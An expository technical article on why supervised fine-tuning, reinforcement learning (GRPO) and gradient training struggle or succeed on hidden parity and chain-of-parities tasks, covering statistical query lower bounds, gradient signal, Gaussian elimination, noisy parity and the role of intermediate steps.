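# When supervised training, reinforcement learning and their combination fail on hidden parity tasks

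## The task, the models and the training methods

In a parity task, the learner must determine whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. In a hidden parity task, it must also work out which positions count. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) chained hidden parities into a task for language models in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They reported that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the two in succession all fail on this task, but that reinforcement learning succeeds if the model at first receives most of a correct solution and only has to finish it.

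### Parity and degree

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. It equals their exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. In the string 1 0 1 1 0, the parity of the bits at positions 1, 3 and 4 is 1 because all three are ones. The parity of the bits at positions 1 and 3 is 0 because there are two ones. The degree of a parity is the number of bits it depends on, which is three in the first example and two in the second.

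Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, study the case in which every bit of the string counts. They call this, in a sense, the most sensitive function of a bit string, because flipping any single bit flips the answer. A hidden parity has the same property on the bits that count, but the learner must also find those bits. There are ten possible sets of three positions in a five-bit string, and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 in an n-bit string. Finding only some of the hidden positions is no better than guessing. If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, a learner that finds only 1 and 3 is right exactly when position 4 holds a 0, which happens half the time on random strings.

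### How a sequence model produces an output

The models here are sequence models, nearly always transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. A sequence model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word fragment in ordinary text and a single bit in the parity task. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, write the procedure down in the usual way. The model converts everything so far (the prompt and its own earlier output) into a probability for each possible next token; the program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a complete output is therefore a product:

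p(y₁ … yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

A model that gives each bit probability ½ assigns any particular string of eight bits a probability of 1/256. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. The probability of the whole output includes the probabilities of these tokens as factors, just as it does for any other tokens, and the later tokens depend on them.

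### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with correct solutions. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each demonstration, in practice by maximising the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all tokens. The earlier tokens y₁ … yₜ₋₁ normally come from the demonstration rather than the model, which is known as teacher forcing. The model therefore trains on every step from a correct starting point, including steps it could not yet have reached by itself.

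Each SFT update treats the demonstration as the only correct continuation. If a task has many correct solutions, the model is trained on whichever one the data contain.

### Reinforcement learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own sampled outputs, called rollouts, instead of on demonstrations. A checking program gives each rollout a numerical reward, and the update makes the tokens in high-reward rollouts more probable. The program can give one reward for the finished output (an outcome reward) or a reward for each intermediate step (a process reward).

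*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared a model trained on final answers alone with one fine-tuned on full human solutions. On school mathematics problems, the two models got similar shares of answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers rested on at least one faulty step, against 11.4% for the fine-tuned model. The ranges between strict and lenient human raters were wide, which makes this gap less certain.

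The algorithm in the parity experiment is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts and scores each against the group's average. With rewards r₁ … r_G, the score, or advantage, of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Amani and colleagues sample eight rollouts per prompt and give a reward of 1 for a fully correct output and 0.1 for an incorrect one with the right number of bits. If one rollout is correct and the other seven only have the right number of bits, the mean reward is 0.2125 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The update makes the correct output more likely and the others slightly less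 likely.

If all eight rollouts are well-formed but wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *VeriGate* (2026) lists this among the known limitations of the method. The 0.1 reward for good form does not help, because it cancels when all the rollouts receive it.

The full GRPO objective also limits how far a single update can move the model and usually penalizes drift from a reference copy. Amani and colleagues leave out this penalty.

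*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO as the same kind of update. Both take an output, compute the direction that raises the log-probability of each of its tokens, and move in that direction by some weight. SFT takes the output from the data and always uses a weight of 1, while GRPO samples the output from the model and uses the advantage as the weight, which can be negative. Whether GRPO learns anything therefore depends on what the model already produces.

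### One after the other

This dependence is why SFT commonly comes before reinforcement learning. GRPO starts from the parameters that SFT produced, in the hope that the model already writes correct solutions often enough for rewards to differ within a group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with and without the supervised start. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of worked conversations, mainly to make the reasoning readable, and then alternated between the two methods.

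R1-Zero started from a model that already solved 15.6% of the problems before reinforcement learning, so a group of 16 rollouts would often include one to reward, an advantage that models don't have on the parity task.

### The chain-of-parities task

The prompt is a string X of L random bits, X₁ … X_L. The model must write 2L bits in the order Y₁, Z₁, Y₂, Z₂, …, Y_L, Z_L. Each Yᵢ is free: 0 and 1 are both acceptable. Each Zᵢ must satisfy

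Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ, with Z₀ = 0.

The table shows three outputs for the prompt with L = 4 and X = 1 0 1 1. A and B are valid, but C is not.

| i | Xᵢ | A: Yᵢ | A: Zᵢ | B: Yᵢ | B: Zᵢ | C: Yᵢ | C: Zᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In output A, Z₁ = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, Z₂ = 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, Z₃ = 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and Z₄ = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, so the model would write 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1. Output B, 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0, is equally correct. It has a different Y sequence and therefore a different Z sequence, and even the last Z value differs.

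Output C has the same Y as A, but its Z₂ is 1 instead of 0. Steps 3 and 4 apply the rule correctly to this wrong value, so the error carries through to the last step. The outcome reward for C is 0.1, the same as for eight random bits.

A process reward would give C more credit, but how much depends on how the reward is defined. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares each step with the correct continuation of what the model actually wrote, so steps 3 and 4 would earn full credit. Uesato and colleagues label every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so steps 3 and 4 would earn none.

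The outcome reward in this task is also stricter than the usual one in mathematics. For word problems, a checker tests only the final number, so a faulty derivation can still earn the reward. Here the model gets no reward if any Z is wrong.

An output has 2L bits, so there are 2²ᴸ possible strings. The L free bits can be chosen in 2ᴸ ways, and the rule then fixes each Z in turn, so 2ᴸ strings are valid. A random string is therefore valid with probability 2ᴸ / 2²ᴸ = 2⁻ᴸ. For L = 4, 16 of the 256 strings are valid, or one in 16. For L = 16, the length used in the experiment, one in 65,536 is valid.

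The Z bits also help the learner. Unrolling the rule shows that Zᵢ is the parity of X₁ … Xᵢ and Y₁ … Yᵢ together, which has degree 2i. Once Zᵢ₋₁ is available, Zᵢ depends on only three bits, Xᵢ, Yᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁. At L = 16, the chain therefore replaces the degree-32 parity for the last position with one parity of degree two for Z₁, since Z₀ is a constant, and parities of degree three for the rest.

The rule is the latent part of the task. The prompt contains X and no instructions, so the model has to infer which earlier bits determine each Z, from examples in supervised training and from rewards in reinforcement learning. At the last position with L = 16, there are 47 earlier bits (16 of X, 16 of Y and 15 of Z), which form 16,215 possible sets of three.

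A model is free to choose Y, so it could copy each Xᵢ into Yᵢ, write 0 for every Z, and always be correct, because the two equal bits cancel. Full reward therefore does not by itself prove that a model has learned the three-bit rule. However, a model does need the rule to predict the Z bits in demonstrations with random Y bits.

### What counts as a separation

A learnability separation consists of a task and a budget of data or computation under which one training method succeeds and another fails. Ordinary gradient training can learn a parity of degree three from enough examples, so the statement "SFT cannot learn this task" is false unless the number of examples is limited. Amani and colleagues set a limit roughly proportional to L, ignoring logarithmic factors, and used 1,024 examples for L = 16.

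*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) adapts learning theory's standard measure of how many examples a learner needs to models that write step by step. A class of rules is learnable with sample complexity m(ε, δ) if some learning procedure, given m(ε, δ) random examples of any rule in the class, reaches an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper treats learning from final answers alone separately from learning from whole chains of thought.

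This definition requires only that *some* procedure exist. To separate SFT from reinforcement learning, we need a narrower statement about particular procedures run on a particular kind of model. A proof can establish such a statement for all models that meet certain assumptions, while an experiment establishes it only for the model, settings and running time tested.

### Three reasons why training can fail

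A trained model may get a task wrong because no setting of its parameters would get it right, because the data are compatible with several rules, or because training fails to find the right setting even though it exists and the data identify it. Statisticians had long studied the first two causes as approximation and estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the effect of imperfect optimisation. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, applied this division to neural networks and located the challenge in the optimisation.

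Neural networks can represent parity, so their failures to learn it have another cause. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) gives an explicit network for any parity over d bits, with a single hidden layer of slightly more than 3d/2 units. For transformers, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one layer cannot compute the parity of all the bits in strings of arbitrary length, that two layers can, and that four suffice under assumptions close to those of practical models. The chain-of-parities task demands much less because it involves only three bits at a time. The same model failed under one kind of training and produced valid outputs after another, so some setting of its parameters must solve the task.

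The data are also sufficient, at least for a learner that knows it is looking for a parity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the statistical requirement for a parity of degree k among n bits as about k log n examples. For the last Z, each wrong set of three bits agrees with a random example half the time, so after 30 examples the chance that any of the 16,214 wrong sets still fits is below one in 60,000. The experiment supplied 1,024 examples. Finding the right set is computationally easy too. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, solves the system as long as the labels contain no errors.

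However, the 1,024 examples determine the rule only if it is known to be a parity of low degree, because many other functions that a large network can represent also fit them. Such a network can also fit the examples by memorising them. In an experiment in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), a network trained on parity labels for images fitted its training set but did no better than random guessing on new inputs. Whether to blame the data or the training for such a result is partly a matter of convention. It seems more useful to count it as a failure of training, because the data contained enough information for another procedure to find the rule.

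Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, describe parities in general as computationally tractable but out of reach for standard gradient-based methods, which adjust parameters in small steps that lower the error. The chain-of-parities results involve this kind of failure, which has more than one explanation. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) recounts earlier work in which the error of a transformer built for parity oscillates strongly as certain key parameters change, which gives gradient descent little indication of how to adjust them.

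*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes the opposite case in a different kind of model, a tree-shaped tensor network, where no false minimum prevents the model from learning parity. A path downhill still exists from a half-learned state, but its order is at least n/2, so on long strings the descent is almost flat at the start.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training on outcome rewards can settle on a wrong sequence of steps even when the model can represent the right one and no statistical barrier exists. In their analysis, the result depends on whether a correct step, when the model takes it, raises the chance that the finished answer passes the check.

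## Theory: how many examples gradient training needs to find a hidden parity

Suppose the training data contain only inputs and final answers. Each input is a random string of d bits, and its answer is the value of a hidden parity of degree k. With d = 50 and k = 3, the parity could depend on any of 19,600 sets of positions. Thirty random examples are almost always enough to rule out all but one of these sets, but according to theory, gradient training needs thousands.

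### Why a nearly right guess scores no better than a wrong one

The calculation is easiest with +1 in place of the bit 0 and −1 in place of the bit 1. The parity of the positions in a set S then becomes a product,

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ over all i in S,

which is −1 exactly when an odd number of those bits are ones. Now compare the true set S with a guess T by multiplying their parities. A position in both sets contributes xᵢ² = 1 and drops out, so only the positions in exactly one of the sets remain. On uniform random bits these are independent and each averages zero, so

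E[χ_S(x) · χ_T(x)] = 0 whenever S ≠ T.

If the hidden set is {1, 3, 4}, the guess {1, 3, 5} gives the correct parity for half of all strings, and so does {7, 8, 9}. So a learner that tries one set after another gets no hint that a guess is close.

This depends on the bits being uniform. If 75% of the bits are zeros, each xᵢ averages 0.5 and the correlation between two parities is 0.5^d, where d is the number of positions that are in one set but not the other. The guess {1, 3, 5} then has a correlation of 0.25 with the hidden parity and is right 62.5% of the time, against 50.8% for {7, 8, 9}, so a learner could improve its guess one position at a time.

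### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model turns this calculation into a lower bound for a large class of algorithms. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, uses a version in which the learner submits queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query specifies a property of labelled examples, such as "bits 1 and 2 are equal and the label is 1", and a tolerance τ. The learner then receives the probability that an example has the property, to within ±τ. Anyone with real data can simulate such a query by averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples. Gradient descent on the expected error fits the model because each component of its gradient is an average over examples.

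A short argument shows how little one query reveals. Let Q(x, y) be 1 if the example has the property and 0 if not, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. Any such Q can be split into a part that ignores the label and a part that is multiplied by it:

Q(x, y) = a(x) + y · b(x)

Here a is half the sum of Q(x, 1) and Q(x, −1), and b is half their difference. Since y = χ_S(x), the probability that the learner asks for is

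E[a(x)] + E[b(x) · χ_S(x)].

Only the second term, the correlation of b with the hidden parity, depends on the hidden set. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions, and b, like a vector of limited length, cannot point far along many of them at once. The squares of its correlations with the parities, summed over all sets S, come to at most E[b²], which is at most 1/4. At most 1/(4τ²) sets can therefore have a correlation larger than τ in magnitude. For every other set, E[a] is an acceptable response, and it contains no information about S.

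If the learner always gets E[a], each query eliminates at most 1/(4τ²) candidates. With τ = 0.1, each query eliminates at most 25 of the 19,600 sets, so the learner needs at least 784 queries. In general, the number of queries needed is about 4τ² times the number of candidate sets, which grows like dᵏ when k and τ are fixed.

Making each query more precise doesn't reduce the total number of examples if every query uses fresh ones. With τ = 0.01, the bound falls to eight queries, but simulating each one takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100, so the total stays near 80,000. A learner can reuse examples across queries to save data, so the number of examples can be smaller than the number of queries.

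Even weak learning, which means predicting slightly but reliably better than chance, is subject to a bound of this kind. Blum and colleagues restate a 1994 theorem that if a class contains D functions that are nearly uncorrelated with one another, weak learning requires either at least ½D^(1/3) queries or a tolerance finer than the inverse of that number. If the hidden set can have any size, D is 2ᵈ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an SQ algorithm must therefore make exponentially many queries or use an exponentially small tolerance. These results don't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

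### The gradient hardly depends on the target

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* applies the same reasoning directly to the gradient. Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, and let h be the target parity. For squared error, the gradient of the expected loss is

E[p_w(x) · ∇p_w(x)] − E[h(x) · ∇p_w(x)].

The first term is the same for every target. The second is a list of correlations between h and the derivatives of the network's output, one for each weight, and those derivatives cannot correlate strongly with many parities either. The paper's theorem bounds the variance of the gradient over a random choice of target:

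variance ≤ G(w)² / (number of candidate targets),

where G(w)² is a bound on the average squared length of ∇p_w. With 19,600 candidates, the gradient for a typical target differs from the average gradient by at most about G/140. If all 2⁵⁰ parities of 50 bits are possible, the figure is about G divided by 33 million. The theorem holds for any differentiable network, so a deeper or wider architecture does not escape it, although G itself may be larger.

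The paper also tested this on random parities in which each position was included with probability one half. The network had one hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent the target. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance in reasonable time.

A small variance is strong evidence that gradient training will fail, but not a proof. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, averages the gradient over a small batch, or sometimes uses a single example, in which case the gradient depends directly on that example's label. According to Shoshani and Shamir, earlier work showed that SGD can learn any parity if the network and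 starting point are contrived to make training carry out Gaussian elimination.

Shoshani and Shamir identify two further gaps in the SQ argument. It assumes that an adversary chooses the errors, whereas the errors in real training are random. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity. If the target is always the parity of all d bits, there is only one candidate, and an algorithm can succeed by outputting it without using the data. Yet this parity is still hard for ordinary networks to learn.

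Their own theorem closes these gaps for one kind of training. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), standard Gaussian starting weights, and gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. The loss is minus the average product of output and label, so a network that computes the parity has loss −1 and one that always outputs zero has loss 0. For any fixed parity of sufficiently many bits, the loss after T steps stays within exp(−k/18) of zero. The probability that this bound fails is also exponentially small in k, unless T is exponentially large. The gradients are so small that the added noise dominates them, and the weights follow nearly a random walk.

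"Sufficiently many" here means that k must be at least 72 times a logarithm that depends on the width, the noise and the number of steps. For 2,000 input bits, 2,000 hidden units, noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 10,000 steps, k must be at least about 1,210. The result explains why ordinary networks fail to learn very long parities, but it does not apply to parities of 3 or 32 bits.

### How training finds a short parity anyway

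For short parities, the gradient contains a usable signal. Although a partly correct guess at the hidden set gets no credit, a network starts out as some function other than a parity, and that function may correlate slightly with many parities at once.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* shows this with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. Apart from its sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of χ_S(x) · xᵢ over all strings, with those that leave the unit inactive counted as zero. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if i is one of the hidden positions, because xᵢ cancels, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise. The unit is active when at least half the input bits are +1, and this majority condition correlates more strongly with small parities than with large ones. The paper calls this difference in correlation a Fourier gap.

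With 51 bits and a hidden pair, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.056 at the two hidden positions and 0.001 at the other 49. An average over 2,000 examples has a sampling error of about 0.016, so the hidden positions already stand out in the first gradient.

The signal weakens quickly as the degree rises. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) puts its initial size at about d^(−(k−1)/2) on the hidden positions and about d^(−(k+1)/2) elsewhere. An average over B examples has an error of about 1/√B, so detecting the signal takes about d^(k−1) examples. For d = 50 and k = 3, the signal is about 1/50 and detecting it takes about 2,500 examples. This agrees with the SQ bound of about dᵏ queries, because each example contributes to d gradient components per unit and is therefore used for d queries.

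### Which counts are theorems

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that in online training, where every step uses a fresh example, an ordinary fully connected network learns a typical target of this difficulty if and only if it trains for about d^(k−1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a minimum of about d steps. They prove a version for Gaussian inputs instead of bits. The proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with the weights repeatedly projected to keep them from growing too large.

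For bits, they prove a lower bound of order dᵏ on the number of correlational queries, a narrower kind of statistical query that measures only how the label correlates with some function of the input. They note that this bound does not strictly apply to online SGD, which works from single examples without the added error that the query model assumes. They therefore only conjecture that online training always needs at least d^(k−1) examples.

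*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that d^(k−1) examples can be enough when the inputs are bits. The proof is for a two-layer network trained by sign gradient descent, which averages the gradient over a batch and moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its component, ignoring components below a threshold. Every weight also shrinks a little at each step. In about half the units, the starting signs make the updates exactly offset this shrinkage at the hidden positions. All the other weights decay, so after a number of steps proportional to k log d, the weights at the hidden positions are nearly all that remain.

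Each unit of the network in this theorem raises its weighted sum to the power k, so its designer must know the parity's degree in advance. Each batch must contain about d^(k−1) examples, and the main proof keeps the second layer fixed. The earlier guarantee in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* used ReLU units but needed about d^(k+1) examples, according to Kou and colleagues.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that about d examples, times a power of log d, suffice to learn a degree-two parity with more ordinary training, in which standard minibatch SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together. At first the network's output is tiny and the units develop almost independently, until some of them align with the hidden pair. The output weights of those units then grow, which makes the units grow faster and lets a small fraction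 of them dominate the network. The theorem holds only for sufficiently large d, and Kou and colleagues observe that the required d grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. The result therefore describes how the number of examples scales with d more than it predicts how many are needed for 50 bits.

These counts apply when every training example is new. Training usually reuses the same data many times, and Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the smallest possible count is then about d^(k/2), or d if that is larger. The table gives the counts for 50 bits without constants and logarithmic factors, which could change any of them considerably.

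| Degree k | Candidate sets | Fresh examples, d^(k−1) | Reused examples, d^(k/2) (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 2,500 | 354 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 125,000 | 2,500 |

For degree three, the 1,024 examples of the chain-of-parities experiment fall between the values in the last two columns. Experiments in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* support the idea that reusing examples reduces the number needed. Networks trained with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and repeated passes over far fewer than dᵏ examples first fitted the training set but did badly on new strings. Much later, they abruptly improved on new strings, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. This shows that training can recover from memorising a parity data set, but it does not establish the exponent k/2.

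Other ways of saving examples require more computation or change the problem. Kou and colleagues list one method that needs only about d examples, but the numbers of units and steps both grow like eᵈ, about 5 × 10²¹ for 50 bits. They also cite a proof that about d examples suffice when the inputs mix sparse and dense strings and training follows a curriculum, which uses the partial credit that non-uniform bits allow.

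A target's simpler terms can also make its higher-degree terms easier to learn. The conjecture of Abbe and colleagues covers sums of parities and replaces the degree with a quantity they call the leap. The leap is the largest number of new positions that any term adds when the terms are arranged in the most favourable order. The parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4, so it should take about d³ steps. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ contains the same degree-four term but has a leap of 1, so it takes only about d steps. Once the network has found x₁ from the first term, finding x₂ from the second is no harder than finding a single bit.

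In a simulation with 100 bits and 300 units, a network was trained on a sum of four terms that depended on 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. Each term included all the bits of the one before. The network learned the terms in order, and its error stayed almost level between drops. These plateaus lasted longer when the network had to find more new bits at once.

### Progress before accuracy rises

Such plateaus make it hard to judge from accuracy whether training is working. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports them for single parities across many kinds of network. The main experiments used 10, 20 or 30 bits, degrees from two to four, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For each combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 runs. Transformers were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long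 time and then fell quickly. The same happened in runs with 50 bits and degree three.

The experiments contradict the idea that training finds the hidden set by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but in a million runs of one set-up, none succeeded near the start. Repeated runs from the same initial weights took similar times even though they saw different examples, so the time depended mostly on the initial weights. Widening the network also stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas a wider random search would keep getting faster.

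During the plateau, the largest change in any network weight from its starting value grew steadily even though the error was flat, and it grew differently when the labels were pure noise.

A simplified network from the same paper explains the shape of the curve. It splits the input into k blocks, each with one hidden position, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. The average gradient changes only the k weights on the hidden positions, and the rate of change of each is the product of the other k − 1. If all k start at the same value w₀, each follows

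dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is w(t) = w₀ / (1 − w₀t), which becomes infinite at time 1/w₀. The weight takes half of this time to double and nine tenths to grow tenfold. Meanwhile, the many irrelevant weights in each block stay the same and still determine most of the output. The error falls only when the relevant weight outweighs all of them together, and by then most of the time has passed. The paper proves that when k is at least three and the blocks are long, this network has an error of at least 49% for almost all of its training time.

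A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn a parity, and an experiment that stops after a fixed number of steps may stop just before accuracy improves. But the hidden progress may be useless until it is complete. In their Gaussian setting, Abbe and colleagues prove that if a narrow network's first layer stops training too early, even by a factor that is only a power of log d, no choice of output weights gives a useful approximation to the target.

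### Gaussian elimination

An algorithm that works with individual examples avoids all of this. With ordinary 0 and 1 bits, let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden set and 0 if not. Every example then gives an equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_d x_d = y (mod 2),

with d unknowns. Adding two examples bit by bit, and adding their labels, gives another correct equation. Take three bits with the hidden set {1, 3} and these examples:

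| Example | Bits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 1 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 1 1 | 0 |

Adding A and C gives 0 0 1 with label 1, so position 3 is in the set. Adding this to B gives 0 1 0 with label 0, so position 2 is not in the set. Adding this second result to A gives 1 0 0 with label 1, so position 1 is in the set.

Gaussian elimination does this systematically, using only slightly more than d examples and a number of operations at most proportional to d³. For 50 bits, there are fewer than 2⁵⁰ wrong sets, and each agrees with 60 random examples with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, so 60 examples leave a unique solution with a probability above 99.9%. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the degree, so a parity of 25 bits is no harder to find than a parity of three, although there are far more candidates.

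The SQ bound does not apply to elimination because elimination uses exact relations between particular examples, which averaging discards. Examples A and C together show that their labels must add up to the value of bit 3, which no single property of a random example reveals. Gradient training lacks these relations, so it has to average over many more examples.

### What noise changes

Elimination depends on correct labels. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s labels is then correct with probability

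½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

With 10% errors, the sum of two labels is correct 82% of the time, and the sum of 25 labels only 50.2% of the time. Elimination on 50 bits typically adds together about 25 examples to isolate one position. On 500 bits it would add about 250, and the advantage over chance would be far too small to measure.

Averaging is much more robust to label errors than elimination is. Errors at rate η multiply every correlation with the label by 1 − 2η, so restoring the original precision takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong. Noise removes most of elimination's advantage over gradient training by making elimination worse.

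Some of the advantage remains when labels are noisy. Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that adds together fewer examples at a time. It groups a very large collection of examples by their bits in one block of positions, adds pairs that match there so that the block becomes zero, and moves on to the next block. After a few rounds, some sums contain a single 1, and each combines few enough examples that its label is still informative. For a constant error rate, the algorithm takes 2^(O(d/log d)) time and as many examples, whereas trying every possible set of positions takes about 2ᵈ time but only about d examples. The improvement is small, but it proves that some problems, such as parities that involve only the first log d · log log d bits, can be learned efficiently from noisy data but not by statistical queries.

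*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* describes a widespread belief that any algorithm for learning short parities from noisy labels needs a number of steps that grows like d to a power proportional to k, even when errors are rare. (If errors are much rarer than one in d, a batch of about d examples often contains none, and elimination still works.) Several cryptographic schemes depend on this belief. If it is correct, the exponent for gradient training on noisy short parities is within a constant factor of the best possible exponent. The labels in the chain-of-parities task contain no errors, so this limit does not apply there, and gradient training can fairly be compared with elimination.

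Work from 2026 still treats noisy parity as hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) describes it as a central benchmark for lower bounds on learning and cites Blum and colleagues' subexponential-time algorithm. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) bases a hardness proof on the assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can recover the hidden set when the error rate is a constant below one half.

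In a related problem, noisy k-XOR, each equation involves only k random positions out of n, while the hidden set can be of any size. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes such equations from ones with random labels using less data than before. For k = 3 and an error rate of n^(−0.8), the number of equations needed falls from about n^1.4 to about n^1.2. With n = 10,000 and constants left out, that is a reduction from about 400,000 equations to about 63,000. In principle 20,000 would be enough, but Bangachev leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can work with so few.

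Bangachev also gives a reason to be cautious about predictions of computational hardness. Low-degree polynomials and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, two standard methods for predicting which statistical problems are hard, give no useful guidance here, and the low-degree prediction is wrong in some cases where the new algorithm succeeds. Neither method captures the algorithm's Gaussian elimination step, just as the SQ model does not capture Gaussian elimination for parities without noise. The note is about noisy equations, not trained networks, and does not affect Abbe and colleagues' two conjectures about how many examples SGD needs.

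## Theory: supervised training when the intermediate steps are given

The counts in the last section apply to data that contain only inputs and final answers. Several proofs show that gradient training learns even very long parities from a moderate number of examples when the demonstrations also include the intermediate steps. Demonstrations for the chain-of-parities task include every step, so its difficulty for SFT needs a separate explanation.

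### Splitting a long parity into short ones

Suppose the hidden positions are 2, 5, 7 and 8, and the input is 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0. The hidden bits are then 1, 1, 1 and 0. Adding them in order modulo 2 gives the running parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, the last of which is the answer. Each running parity after the first is the exclusive-or of the previous one and a new input bit, both of which are already in the sequence. A demonstration that includes the running parities therefore replaces one parity of degree four with a copied bit and three parities of degree two.

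The steps can also form a tree, as in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022). The first steps give the parity of each pair of hidden bits, the next give the parity of each pair of those results, and so on until one bit remains. In the example, the pairs give 0 and 1, whose parity is 1.

The intermediate steps greatly reduce the search for long parities. With 64 input bits and a degree of 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible hidden sets. The tree has 31 steps, and even at the last step there are only 94 earlier tokens, which form 4,371 pairs. By the d^(k−1) rule from the last section, a parity of degree two takes about d examples, and each demonstration contains one example of every step.

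### Why training on correct prefixes is enough

Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier steps during training, so a mistake at step 3 doesn't spoil the training signal for step 4, and the model can learn each step separately. At test time the model must rely on its own earlier steps, so its mistakes can accumulate.

Wies and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, measured with correct prefixes. This holds because the first mistake in a chain always follows a correct prefix, which is the situation the model trained on. If each of 31 steps has an error rate of 0.1%, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time. At 2% per step, the limit rises to 62%, so the steps have to be nearly perfect for the bound to be useful.

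### Polynomial against exponential

Wies and colleagues use this bound to prove a gap between training with and without intermediate steps for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The target is the parity of half of the d input bits, and SGD trains only the weights that update the hidden state. When the data includes the tree of intermediate parities, SGD brings the average error below ε in about (d/ε)² updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, with one example per update. Without the tree, the error stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

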